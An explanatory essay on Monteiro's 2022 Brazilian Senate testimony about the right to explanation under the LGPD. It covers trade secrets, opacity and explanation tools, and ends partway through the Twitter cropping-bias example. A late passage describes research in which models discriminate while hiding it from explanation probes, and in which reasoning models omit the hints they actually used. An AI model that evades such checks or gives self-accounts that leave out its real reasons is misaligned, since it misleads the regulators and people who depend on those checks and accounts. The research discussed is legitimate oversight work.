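# Renato Leite Monteiro's 2022 testimony to the Brazilian Senate's commission of jurists on artificial intelligence

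## The hearing, the speaker and the law already in force

On 12 May 2022 Renato Leite Monteiro, a Brazilian data protection lawyer who then worked at Twitter, spoke by video link to a commission of jurists that was drafting a law on artificial intelligence for Brazil's Senate. He discussed the right to an explanation, which concerns what people may learn about an automated process that makes decisions about them, so that they can challenge it. Monteiro said that Brazilians already had this right under their general data protection law, Law 13.709 of 2018 (LGPD), and that the difficulty was making it work.

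### The commission and its hearings

By early 2022 the Senate had three AI bills before it. RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* names Senator Styvenson Valentim as the author of PL (projeto de lei, or bill) 5.051/2019 and Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo as the author of PL 872/2021. The third, PL 21/2020, was probably the most debated. It came from Eduardo Bismarck, a member of the lower house, and had already passed there. Bismarck explained his approach at the commission's opening meeting, which Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) reproduces in full. He said he had deliberately written a bill of principles and had not tried to foresee everything AI involves. He hoped it would bring Brazil patents, university research and wealth.

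Some of the jurists at the hearing wanted the law to contain more than principles. Clara Iglesias Keller asked for substantive and procedural rights, and for ways to contest the use of AI systems. She also warned against the bill's encouragement of self-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake. Filipe Medon did not want a law that merely repeated guidelines from international documents.

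Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco had created the commission on 17 February 2022 to prepare a "substitutivo", a single text to replace all three bills. Senator Eduardo Gomes delivered Pacheco's message at the opening meeting. It listed questions that Congress had yet to answer, including who is legally responsible when an AI system causes or mediates an event, and how to combat the racist potential of facial recognition. Pacheco expected specialists in Brazilian and comparative law to help legislators judge such matters with a better technical understanding.

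The commission (CJSUBIA) had eighteen members. Its chair was Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, responsible for the draft. The commission's rules and work plan, Senado Federal's *Regulamento da Comissão de Juristas*, gave it 120 days from 30 March, but it did not approve its final report until 1 December (Senado Federal, 2022). The report included the draft that later became bill PL 2338/2023.

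Public hearings were held on four days in April and May, with three panels a day. Each panel had an hour and three quarters. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) for 28 April, the transcript of the first hearing, each guest had fifteen minutes to speak, with half an hour of debate at the end.

| Date | Panels and subjects |
|---|---|
| 28 April | 1: what to regulate; 2: models of regulation; 3: foundations and principles |
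| 29 April | 4: economic and social context, benefits; 5: experience in particular sectors; 6: degrees of risk, unacceptable risks and precaution |
| 12 May | 7: bias and discrimination; 8: reliability, including security, accuracy and traceability; 9: rights and duties |
| 13 May | 10: civil liability; 11: supervision and the choice of regulator; 12: regulatory instruments for innovation |

Commission members could propose guests, taking into account racial and gender diversity and the representation of different sectors. Cueva made the final decision on whom to invite.

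### Panel 9

Panel 9 was on transparency and explainability, review and the right to human intervention, and the correction of bias. Two commission members, Keller and the consumer law scholar Claudia Lima Marques, moderated it. Marques opened by asking how a new AI law could make coherent use of the rights in existing statutes, and whether principles alone would be enough.

The organisers had invited six guests. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 4ª Reunião* (2022), the day's agenda, marks two as absent: Teresa Moreira of the UN trade and development body Unctad, and Ramon Vilarino of a research group on algorithms. The other four, all lawyers, discussed how to explain machine-learning systems. People with technical backgrounds had spoken on Panel 8 that morning.

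Bianca Kremer, who taught digital law and belonged to the civil society group Coding Rights, spoke first. She asked whether the public sector needs certain AI systems at all, a question that comes before any about explanation. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the verbatim transcript for 12 May, her main example was Projeto Hórus, a Microsoft system that began as a pilot in the Argentine province of Salta. It used data on more than 12,000 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, including their ethnicity, their neighbourhood and whether they had hot water at home, to predict teenage pregnancy five or six years ahead, with a promised accuracy of 86 per cent. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires found inflated results and gross statistical errors, yet the system spread to other provinces and, in 2019, to Campina Grande in north-eastern Brazil. Kremer later added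 that an AI law should not simply extend the LGPD's way of regulating, because bias also enters when developers set a system's objective and choose its variables. This is a difficulty for anyone who starts from data protection, as Monteiro did.

Bruno Miragem, of the consumer law institute Brasilcon, was more comfortable with the existing statutes. He advised the commission not to narrow or contradict the LGPD's definitions, and to leave liability to the regimes that already governed each kind of legal relationship. But he also gave an example of a right with little practical effect. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça had recognised a duty to be transparent about the criteria behind consumers' credit scores. Its ruling left open which information a lender must give and in what form, and Miragem thought the legislature should settle this.

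Monteiro followed Miragem, and Diego Machado of the Federal University of Viçosa closed the panel. Machado spoke about contestability, which means that people can dispute a system's results or the system itself. He described a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which families received demands for repayment, some above 100,000 euros, after a risk-profiling system had looked for likely fraud. In Brazil, a court had blocked facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, and its ruling emphasized that the operator had disclosed little about how the system worked. Machado wanted the new law to impose clear duties to document how developers build, train and test a system, and to require impact assessments that continue while it is in use. His proposal depended on the kind of information Monteiro discussed, because people need to know about a system to contest it.

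### Monteiro's career and his two roles

Monteiro had worked on this question for years before the hearing. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's profile *Renato Monteiro*, he took an active part in discussing and drafting the LGPD, and he holds a master's degree in constitutional law from the Federal University of Ceará and degrees in technology law from New York and Singapore. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in its profile *Renato Leite Monteiro*, adds that he had been a law firm partner, a university teacher and an expert for the Council of Europe. In 2018, the year the LGPD passed, he published a paper arguing that the law contains a right to explanation. In 2021 he completed a doctoral thesis at the University of São Paulo on putting that right into practice. He said much of what he told the commission came from his doctoral research.

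He was also a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, which by its own account began as a training school in 2018 and added a separate research association in 2020.

Monteiro introduced himself to the commission as Twitter's lead for privacy and data protection and as a founder of Data Privacy Brasil, and the agenda listed him under both organizations. He spoke in both roles. In the first part of his speech, he made legal arguments from his research. In the second, he described Twitter's work on its algorithms in the first person plural and ended by warning that legislation should not create extra barriers to market entry. He closed by offering the commission further help from himself and Twitter.

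Monteiro's reading of the LGPD and his account of Twitter's good practice deserve separate weight. The first predates the speech and can be judged against the text of the law. He gave the second as a Twitter employee. When time ran short, he chose to go into detail on trade secrets from his list of obstacles to explanation, and a technology company has an obvious interest in that subject. But he asked for a balance between secrecy and fundamental rights.

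He also knew commission members Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda. Bioni had founded Data Privacy Brasil with him, and in the speech Monteiro called his own proposals a "toolbox", a term he credited to Bioni. Doneda was one of the principal drafters of the LGPD, and Monteiro had contributed to the debates on that law. Counting Monteiro, Data Privacy Brasil had guests on the agenda of three of the twelve panels. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 3ª Reunião* (2022) lists Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes for Panel 6, and Senado Federal's *Pauta da 5ª Reunião* (2022) lists Rafael Zanatta, from the organisation's research association, for Panel 11.

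The commission was receptive to the argument that the LGPD already provided much of the regulation AI needed. Miriam Wimmer, a commission member who worked at Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had urged her colleagues in March to preserve what the LGPD had achieved. But Doneda had warned at that meeting against treating AI regulation as a simple continuation of earlier internet and data laws, because the concepts and tools for AI were far less settled.

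### What the LGPD already required

The LGPD governs how companies and public bodies use personal data. It gives rights to the data subject, the person the data is about, and places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Three of its articles matter most for Monteiro's argument.

Article 6 sets out ten principles for all processing, whether for a mailing list or a machine-learning model. One is transparency, which requires that data subjects have clear, precise and easily accessible information about the processing and who carries it out. The others include free access, prevention of harm, non-discrimination and accountability.

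Article 19 gives data subjects a right of access, whether or not an automated decision has been made. A data subject can ask whether an organisation holds data about her and can obtain the data, either immediately in simplified form or within fifteen days in a full statement. The full statement must give the origin of the data, the criteria used and the purpose of the processing.

Article 20 covers decisions that affect a person's interests and are based solely on automated processing of personal data, including decisions that build a profile of her as a worker, consumer or borrower. If a bank refuses a loan using software alone, the applicant can request a review of the decision and clear and adequate information on the criteria and procedures behind it. The bank must provide that information, subject to its trade secrets. If it withholds the information on those grounds, the ANPD may audit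 the processing for discriminatory aspects.

Under the article, the ANPD may audit only for discrimination and has no duty to audit at all. The article does not entitle the applicant to an account of what the auditors find. Articles 6 and 19 contain the same reservation for trade secrets, and none of the three articles uses the word "explanation".

The word "solely" also limits Article 20. A bank could argue that the article does not apply once an employee has approved the software's recommendation, however little thought the employee gave it. Victor Marcel Pinheiro, a commission member, raised this issue at Panel 9 when he asked whether the new law should also cover systems that decisively influence a decision without making it alone.

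### How the right to human review disappeared

The original text of Article 20, from August 2018, provided for review "by a natural person", meaning a human. In December 2018 President Michel Temer deleted those words through Provisional Measure 869, a decree that took effect immediately but needed Congress's later approval. People still had a right to a review, but an organisation could now satisfy it by running the case through another program.

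Congress tried to restore human review when it converted the measure into law in 2019. It added a third paragraph to Article 20 requiring review by a natural person, under ANPD rules that would take account of the organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019, saying it would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups, and would harm credit analysis and the supply of credit. Congress let the veto stand. Since the LGPD's main provisions took effect only in September 2020, the original guarantee was never in force.

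On Panel 7 of the hearing on 12 May, Jamila Venturini of the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales described research by the Brazilian centre InternetLab on the emergency benefit that the government paid during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal. People it refused had to go to court, and their cases overloaded the judicial system.

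Medon asked Panel 9 whether the AI bill should restore review by a natural person and whether it should adopt the sliding scale of the vetoed paragraph. Pinheiro worried that some systems make millions of decisions in a very short time and nobody could review them all. Miragem agreed that a general right to human review was unworkable. He suggested reserving it for higher risks or more serious harms, or letting affected people trigger an audit of the whole system instead of a review of one decision. Machado distinguished human review of a finished decision from human intervention throughout a system's life. He favoured intervention and was inclined to think the bill need not restore review. Kremer ran out of time before she reached the subject.

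Monteiro did not address the question of whether the reviewer should be human. Senado Federal records a single reply from him to several questions, and it concerns transparency, explanation and people's control over algorithms.

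## The right to explanation he found in the data protection law

### The definition

Anyone who asks for a review, by a human or by software, needs to know what there is to dispute, and Monteiro built his definition of the right to explanation around that need. According to Senado Federal's transcript, he described a right to receive sufficient and intelligible information on the logic, form and criteria of an automated process. The information must allow the data subject, and society, to understand the process given their own context and cognitive limits. Its purpose is to prevent discriminatory, illegitimate or unwanted practices, which can harm individuals and groups. People must be able to challenge such practices and have them reviewed, by exercising their rights and through due process. He placed the right within a wider system of oversight and accountability that protects fundamental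 rights.

"Sufficient" and "intelligible" can conflict. A complete description of a credit model might satisfy an engineer but mean nothing to a loan applicant, which is why the definition refers to context and cognition. The mention of society is more ambitious, since Monteiro said that those who use algorithms are accountable first to the data subject and then to society. Under Article 20 of the LGPD, the data subject makes the request, and Monteiro did not tell the commission who would make it on society's behalf.

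Monteiro had changed his definition over four years. In *Existe um direito à explicação na Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados* (2018), he limited the right to data subjects and to the logic and criteria used to process their own data. His doctoral thesis, *Desafios para a efetivação do direito à explicação* (2021), extended the right to society and required an explanation to let people foresee the effects of the processing. He left foresight out of the definition he gave the commission, which makes the duty easier to meet because a company can describe its criteria without predicting how they will affect someone.

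Monteiro did not think a company had to publish its source code to provide an explanation. The aim was to give people useful information, and he thought lines of code would only overload them. He called transparency obligations a fundamental step towards explanation, but said that information alone may not help people understand a process well enough to contest it. For example, a bank that tells its customers it uses automated scoring has been transparent about that, but it has explained very little until a rejected applicant can understand how the scoring works and what it takes into account.

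### From credit scores to a general right

The 2018 paper opens with a customer asking a bank for a mortgage on a first home. The customer has no debts and an adequate salary. The manager types in the customer's taxpayer number, and the system returns an interest rate far above the advertised one, too high for the purchase to go ahead. The manager cannot explain the rate because a program sets it.

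Credit was the only field in which Monteiro found that Brazilians could demand an explanation before the LGPD. A 2011 law on databases of payment histories, the Lei do Cadastro Positivo, let consumers learn the main elements and criteria of a risk analysis, subject to business secrecy, and request a review of decisions made exclusively by automated means. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) then ruled that lenders could use credit scores without consent, within certain limits. It summarized its position in Súmula 550, a short statement of settled case law that entitles consumers to ask which personal information went into a score and where it came from. In another case, the court held that people could sue to learn the main elements and criteria if these had affected their attempts to obtain credit.

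Monteiro argued that the LGPD had absorbed these rights and extended them to every sector, so courts should interpret it as the STJ had interpreted credit law. This gave him a Brazilian precedent, but Súmula 550 is narrower than his definition of the right. It covers the data and their sources, but not how much each item counts or how the model combines them. Miragem complained at the hearing that nobody had settled how lenders should comply with the súmula. The same problem could arise whenever a court recognises a right of this kind and leaves the details open.

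### The argument for an unwritten right

In the thesis, Monteiro concedes that no Brazilian statute expressly creates a general right to explanation. He says a legal right can arise in three ways: a statute can state it, interpreters can draw it from several provisions read together in light of their purpose, or they can derive it from the moral values underlying the legal order. He relies on the last two. He borrows the Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio's idea that a legal system can fill its own gaps, by analogy and from its general principles.

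Monteiro's argument from the LGPD starts with the right to request a review. Such a request is of little use unless the applicant can point to an error in the data or say why a factor should not apply to her, and she cannot do either without knowing which factors mattered. Article 20 already requires "clear and adequate" information on criteria and procedures. Monteiro cited three Brazilian scholars, Souza, Perrone and Magrani, who read "adequate" as adequate for exercising the person's other rights. The LGPD's principles, which he also cited to the commission, support this reading.

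This is a good argument for the core of the right, because Article 20 can have no practical effect unless people receive enough information to make a meaningful request for review. It is weaker support for the broader parts of his definition, such as what society may learn about a system when no data subject has asked.

Monteiro added constitutional grounds, beginning with human dignity. Automated systems use only fragments of data about people to sort them into profiles, and attach advantages or disadvantages to each profile. An explanation gives people some control over how a system represents them. This leads to informational self-determination, the idea that people should have a say in what others do with their data. In the thesis he cites a 2020 case in which Justice Rosa Weber of the Supreme Federal Court recognised data protection as a fundamental right in itself. Congress wrote that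 right into the constitution in February 2022, three months before the hearing.

His other constitutional ground was due process. Courts and public agencies must publish their decisions, and Monteiro thinks a similar duty should apply when an algorithm allocates something people need, such as the emergency benefit paid during the pandemic. He thinks people should be able to learn the rules and how the system applied them in each case. He draws on American scholars, including Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who proposed in 2014 that credit-scoring systems keep audit trails and let consumers see how hypothetical changes to their credit history would alter their scores. But they acknowledged that American law did not require full due process from credit bureaus, which are private companies. They were recommending values to guide oversight, so their work supports Monteiro's view of what the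 law should be more than his reading of current law.

Monteiro took the free development of personality from civil law. Brazil's Civil Code protects personality rights, such as the rights to one's name and image, and does not allow people to transfer or waive them. He follows Bioni in treating the code's list as open to new rights. If explanation is one of these rights, customers cannot give it up in exchange for a service.

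These broader grounds give judges a reason to read the LGPD generously where its wording is unclear, but a bank cannot learn from them what to write to a rejected applicant. Monteiro thought that justifying the right was no longer the main challenge, and the thesis quotes Bobbio making almost the same point about human rights. But Bobbio was discussing rights that states had already proclaimed, whereas a right that no statute names still needs a defence whenever a company denies that it exists.

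### The European dispute

European scholars had argued over the same question under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR requires "meaningful information" about the logic of certain automated decisions, but the word "explanation" appears only in its non-binding preamble. As Monteiro recounts the debate, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished an account of how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision. They found only a limited right to the general account, which they called a right to be informed. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that a right to explanation follows from the duty to give meaningful information, since people need that information to use their other rights.

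Monteiro sided with Selbst and Powles, and the Brazilian text makes their position easier to defend. Article 20, in the binding part of the law, requires information on the criteria and procedures used "for the automated decision". A person can also ask for this information after the decision, when there are reasons to give. Wachter's distinction still matters because a bank could describe its general criteria and claim to have complied, without saying which of them led it to refuse a particular applicant.

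In 2018 Monteiro went further and concluded that Brazilian law offered substantially broader protection than the GDPR. The table compares the two on the points he discussed in the paper and the thesis.

| | LGPD | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Allowed, with rights for the data subject | Prohibited unless needed for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
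| Effect on the person | The decision affects her interests | The decision has legal or similarly significant effects |
| Human involvement | No express right | Required when a contract or consent permits the decision |
| Anonymised data used to profile an identified person | Can count as personal data | Not included, according to Monteiro's 2018 paper |

He based his conclusion mainly on the rule about anonymised data and on the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. The exceptions are weak support, because a European who loses the protection against automated decisions under one of them can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result. Monteiro also quoted an earlier version of the LGPD's Article 20, which still guaranteed human review. In the thesis he kept the hypothesis that the Brazilian right is broader, but in his detailed comparison he found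 the LGPD broader than the GDPR on some points and narrower on others.

Monteiro also reports a more practical objection from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who doubted that a right to explanation was the remedy people needed. They argued that many people would rather have a different decision than an explanation of the one they got, and that few have the time or knowledge to use technical information. They called the belief that disclosure alone protects people a "transparency fallacy". Monteiro accepted much of this when he told the commission that the long-term goal should be to give people control over the algorithms they deal with.

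### Objections at the hearing

Pinheiro's question about the word "solely" exposed a gap in Article 20, and Monteiro did not answer it directly. His definition refers to an "automated process" without that limit, but it cannot widen the statute. His best reply would have been Article 19 of the LGPD, which entitles people to the criteria used in processing their data even if an employee made the final decision. Someone whose loan application was handled by both software and a bank clerk could therefore learn something about the criteria but could not use Article 20 to demand a review.

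Kremer's warning against extending the LGPD's approach to all of AI is harder to answer. She told the commission that the LGPD was never meant to prohibit the processing of any data and that it promotes informational self-determination. A right to explanation built on that law helps people contest how an organisation uses a system, but gives them little help in arguing that the system should not exist. Monteiro had identified a related limit in his thesis. The LGPD protects information about an identified or identifiable person, and some statistical inferences can affect people's rights without clearly fitting that definition.

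Machado distinguished an explanation from a justification. A lender might accurately tell an applicant that it refused her because of her neighbourhood, but she still would not know whether it was entitled to count that against her. He said that people often want a justification when someone restricts their rights. He also cautioned that techniques for explaining AI systems were neither precise nor very reliable, so the explanation itself might be wrong.

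Monteiro's definition needs a separate standard for deciding which practices are illegitimate. The thesis takes one from the lawyer Marcela Mattiuzzo's work on the LGPD's ban on unlawful or abusive discrimination. She argues that every algorithm generalises about groups, and that this is often acceptable. Discrimination is unlawful when a system uses prohibited information or relies on faulty statistics. It can be abusive even when the statistics are correct, if the result unduly harms a person's rights. On this view, a rejected applicant needs both the explanation, as evidence, and the rule against discrimination, as the test to apply to it.

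### The trade-secret limit

Monteiro spent more of his speech on trade secrets than on any other obstacle to explanation. According to Senado Federal, he said the term appears in fourteen passages of the LGPD, mostly to balance access to information. His count is slightly high, since the amended law mentions commercial and industrial secrets about a dozen times. He inferred from the repetition that legislators wanted to protect such secrets, and he said they must be balanced against fundamental rights. But the number of mentions does not determine which interest should prevail. One mention even weakens secrecy, because a company that relies on it to withhold information under Article 20 may be audited.

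He also warned that disclosing how a system operates could make it vulnerable and help people manipulate it for unethical or illegal ends. This is a reasonable concern about a fraud detector's exact thresholds, but a much less convincing reason not to tell an applicant which facts about her led to a refusal. Citron and Pasquale, whom Monteiro discusses in the thesis, accepted that some consumers might game a credit score if they knew how it worked, but did not think this outweighed the case for openness. They suggested that neutral experts could examine a confidential system, which would protect the company's secrets while exposing the system's errors.

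Monteiro's position leaves a conflict between the right to explanation and trade secrecy unresolved. Most of a company's technical secrets should be safe if an explanation does not require source code, but Monteiro writes in the thesis that the criteria themselves may reveal a business strategy and so fall under the trade-secret limit. His definition of the right includes understanding those criteria, so a company that claimed secrecy broadly could withhold the central part of the explanation. The LGPD does not define a trade secret, and in 2018 Monteiro left it to the ANPD, legal scholars and the courts to decide what companies could withhold.

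In both the paper and the thesis, his remedy for a refused explanation was an ANPD audit, which he thought would require highly specialised staff. At the hearing he did not name the audit power, but he called for authorities with more capacity and autonomy to obtain information. An audit might uncover discrimination that an individual would never detect, but its limits under Article 20 make it a poor substitute for an explanation.

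The EU Court of Justice addressed the same conflict in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

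The ruling does not bind Brazil, but it supports Monteiro's distinction between an explanation and the publication of code. It also largely settles the European dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. It goes further on trade secrets than the LGPD's audit power, because the authority or court must consider what the individual is entitled to know, not only whether the system discriminates.

Brazilian law has moved more slowly. In 2024 the STJ applied the LGPD to a driver whom the ride-hailing company 99 had removed from its platform. It treated the information behind his removal as personal data and said that platforms must tell drivers the reason for such a decision and let them request a review, although a platform may suspend a driver immediately over a serious accusation. The ruling extends the reasoning of the credit cases to decisions about work, as Monteiro had argued the LGPD should.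 In November 2024, more than four years after the law's main provisions took effect, the ANPD was still asking the public how it should regulate Article 20.

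## How he proposed to make explanations work

Monteiro told the commission that the biggest gap in the debate was how a bank or a ministry should put the right to explanation into practice. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, he saw technical, legal and institutional limits, but thought existing legal instruments could overcome them at least in part.

### Opacity and weak regulators

Monteiro described three kinds of opacity. A company may keep its methods secret, it may disclose them to people who lack the mathematics or programming to follow them, or the model may work in a way that nobody can fully follow, including the engineers who built it. He did not tell the commission where this classification came from, but in his thesis he credits Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*.

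Burrell's example of the last problem is a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Anyone can read the list of weights and see which words the filter associates with spam. Explaining why the filter rejected a particular email is much harder, because the result depends on the combined effect of many small weights. Image recognition is harder still to explain, because a neural network breaks a picture into tiny groups of pixels, which need not match any shape a person would mention when saying what the picture shows.

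The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A court can order a company to disclose a secret, and a good writer can put technical material into plain language, but neither can give a simple reason for a model's decision if there isn't one. Monteiro adds in the thesis that people's knowledge of technology varies, so an explanation that one customer understands may confuse another.

Opacity would matter less if a capable regulator could investigate on the public's behalf. Monteiro asked for the ANPD and sectoral regulators to have more capacity and autonomy to obtain information. The ANPD was then part of the president's office, which was awkward because it also supervises the government's use of data. Its powers went beyond those in Article 20 of the LGPD. Monteiro points out in the thesis that Article 55-J lets it audit data processing as part of its general enforcement work, not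 only to look for discrimination. But the ANPD's internal rules of March 2021 did not specify who was qualified to conduct an audit or how deep it should go.

Some of what he asked for came later. A provisional measure in June 2022 separated the ANPD from the president's office, and another in September 2025 turned it into a regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts.

### The regulatory toolbox

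Monteiro proposed a "regulatory toolbox" from which an organisation or a regulator would choose according to the case. The three instruments he named were transparency obligations, impact reports and powers to obtain information. In an impact report, an organisation describes how it processes personal data, what risks this creates for people and what it is doing to reduce them.

The thesis adds audits, which take two main forms. In a bias audit, researchers feed a system matched cases that differ only in a trait such as race or sex, and compare the results. They do not need the code, and the company may not know about the test. A regulatory inspection covers the system's whole life and the organisation around it, and requires either legal powers or the company's cooperation. Monteiro warns that reading code reveals little about how a system behaves in practice, since much depends on its training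 data.

He also favours "explainability by design", in which developers decide at the start who will need explanations and what kind, collect data with that in mind, and add a second model to explain the main one if it is opaque. This could save trouble later, because an organisation cannot easily reconstruct the reasons for a decision if it kept no record of them.

An organisation would choose among these instruments by first considering the risk of the use and the opacity of the system. The thesis divides each into three levels.

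| Level | Risk | Opacity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Harm is unlikely, easily reversed and no worse than an annoyance | Anyone can readily follow the inputs, steps and results |
| Middle | Harm is plausible, or affects property, reputation or access to goods, but is easily reversed | Specialists can follow the process |
| Highest | Failure is likely, or could severely damage rights, freedom or health | The inputs and results are known, but not the steps between them |

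Monteiro applies this to three uses. He rates police facial recognition highest on both scales. He considers ride-hailing and delivery platforms high risk because their algorithms affect people's income and can block them from working, but specialists could understand these algorithms. He rates systems that look for fraud in social benefits the same way. His example is Michigan's MiDAS system, which cut off unemployment benefits without human supervision between 2013 and 2015. The state reviewed the system's fraud findings and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

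Monteiro proposes that the more opaque a system is, the more an organisation should do to explain it. The rule is sensible, but all three of his examples are high risk, so they give little idea of how much less explanation he would accept for lower-risk systems. His opacity scale also leaves out secrecy. He acknowledges that platforms and fraud detectors are more opaque in practice because companies protect their methods, but he doesn't change their rating to reflect this. A system can therefore be rated in the middle of the scale even when nobody outside the company can see how it works.

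Next, the organisation would consider the person receiving the explanation. Monteiro listed four elements for the commission:

- **Context** includes the field in which the system operates, the rights at stake and how urgent the decision is.
- **Need** depends on who is asking and why. He mentioned consumers, users, engineers, developers and regulators.
- **Complexity** affects how much translation the explanation requires.
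- **The possibility of challenge** concerns whether the person can contest the decision and get it reviewed.

These overlap with the two variables, since context includes risk and complexity is much the same as opacity, but need is a useful addition. The thesis draws on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things in everyday life. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, they expect a few relevant causes rather than a complete list, and probabilities alone rarely satisfy them. Monteiro also thinks organisations should design explanations for a representative member of the group they serve, because they cannot write a new one for every person.

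The thesis goes further than Article 20 on the ability to challenge decisions. Monteiro argues that withholding meaningful information seriously violates people's rights even when a decision is only partly automated. This would have answered Pinheiro's question about the word "solely", though it rests on Monteiro's broader theory of due process rather than the article's wording.

In the thesis, Monteiro applies the four elements to COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. He says that the public needs impact reports, audits and records of how the system reaches its results, preferably before courts start using it, and that defendants also need the reasons for their own score in time to dispute it.

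Monteiro cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi's three dimensions of a good explanation: accuracy, simplicity and relevance. They come from a paper Floridi wrote with David Watson. In the thesis, an accurate explanation retraces what the algorithm did, a simple one is something the recipient can understand, and a relevant one helps the recipient respond to the decision. At the hearing, Monteiro gave a looser account, in which accuracy meant taking the recipient into consideration. The thesis version is better because an explanation can suit its audience and still be false.

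### One loan, three explanations

Monteiro's 2018 paper describes a home-loan applicant who has no debts but whose bank quotes a rate far above the advertised one. The case is a good test of the toolbox, which does not even settle the level of risk. The bank could call the risk moderate because it can recalculate a rate in minutes, but the applicant could reply that someone else may have bought the flat by then.

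The table illustrates what the bank might tell three different people. The cause of the high rate and all the figures are invented.

| Recipient | Purpose | What the bank would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | To correct an error or contest the rate | The system quoted 14 per cent instead of the advertised 10, mainly because a credit bureau lists an unpaid debt under your taxpayer number. Without that entry, the rate would have been 10.5 per cent. Here is how to dispute the entry and request a review. |
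| Bank's engineer | To find out whether the system worked properly | The data used and their sources, the version of the model, the effect of each variable on the rate, the error rates from testing, and the rule for matching debts to taxpayer numbers |
| Regulator | To judge whether the bank treats applicants lawfully | The impact report, the full criteria, a comparison of rates by race, sex and region, records of similar complaints, and access to the system for independent tests |

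The applicant's version includes a counterfactual explanation, a description of how the result would have changed if some fact had been different. Monteiro discusses the idea in the thesis, drawing on Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell. Such an explanation shows people what to contest or change without revealing how the model works, so it also protects most trade secrets.

Miragem proposed a simpler division at the hearing. According to Senado Federal, he distinguished clear, accessible information for the general public from technical information for associations, public bodies and auditors. Monteiro's approach is more precise about what each explanation is for. An engineer and a regulator can both read technical documents, but the engineer wants to fix a fault, while the regulator wants to know whether thousands of other customers have the same problem.

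Miragem wanted the legislature to decide what an explanation must contain, while Machado doubted that more detail in the statute would help and preferred to leave it to a regulator. Monteiro asked for future rules to take his elements into account, but he did not propose a minimum that every explanation must meet. This flexibility makes sense for a law that covers both mortgages and facial recognition. But it also lets a bank decide what its customers need to know, which is a serious weakness when the bank does not want its decisions challenged. A law could require every explanation to include at least the main reasons, the source of the data and a way to contest the result, and let the rest vary with context.

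### Can the explanations be trusted?

The invented example is also easy to explain, because one wrong record accounts for most of the difference. If the rate reflected forty small factors, the bank would need a technique for deciding which mattered, and Machado's doubts about such techniques would apply.

One common method is LIME, which Monteiro mentions in the thesis. To explain a single decision, LIME runs the model on many slightly altered versions of the case and fits a simple formula to the results. The applicant learns how each factor counts in that formula, which only approximates the model.

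A dishonest company can exploit explanation methods that test a model on artificial cases. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated by race when they assessed real people, but not when they detected these artificial cases. The explanations therefore pointed to harmless factors. A regulator who relied on them would have missed the discrimination, though a bias audit using realistic cases could have found it.

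More recent evidence supports Machado's caution. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, warned in *Managing Explanations* (2025) that the techniques available to financial firms can be inaccurate and unstable. Instability is a particular problem for the right to explanation, because two applicants with nearly identical files could receive different reasons.

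Asking a language model to explain itself is no safer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. The study tested general-purpose models from early 2025, not credit systems, but a lender that relied on a language model's explanation of its own decision could pass on a convincing account that omitted the real reason.

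Counterfactual explanations are easier to test. The bank can remove the disputed debt, run the model again and see whether the rate falls to 10.5 per cent. But there may be many true counterfactuals, so the bank could tell the applicant that a larger deposit would have lowered the rate and never mention the debt.

Another option is to avoid opaque models when the stakes are high. In his thesis, Monteiro reports computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that developers can often build an interpretable model that is just as accurate. For a mortgage, this might be a scorecard that adds and subtracts points for a few facts. Monteiro presents this as one position in the debate, and his toolbox does not require it. Given the evidence on explanation techniques, it deserves a more prominent place in the toolbox, at least for decisions about credit, benefits or liberty.

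### The Twitter case

Monteiro ended his speech with two examples from Twitter's own experience, both about the algorithm that cropped photographs to fit users' timelines. Twitter had introduced it in 2018. The algorithm predicted which point in an image would attract the most attention and centred the crop there.

Users noticed that Twitter's image previews seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. They tested this by posting images that contained one of each and seeing which face appeared in the preview. They were in effect running an informal bias audit, without an explanation from the company or access to the code. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before release and found none.

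Three Twitter researchers, Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, then carried out a more systematic test, which they described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They took photographs of celebrities labelled by race and gender, joined random pairs from different groups and recorded which person the model chose. An even-handed model would have chosen each group half the time. Twitter reported these departures from an even split:

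| Comparison | Group favoured | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

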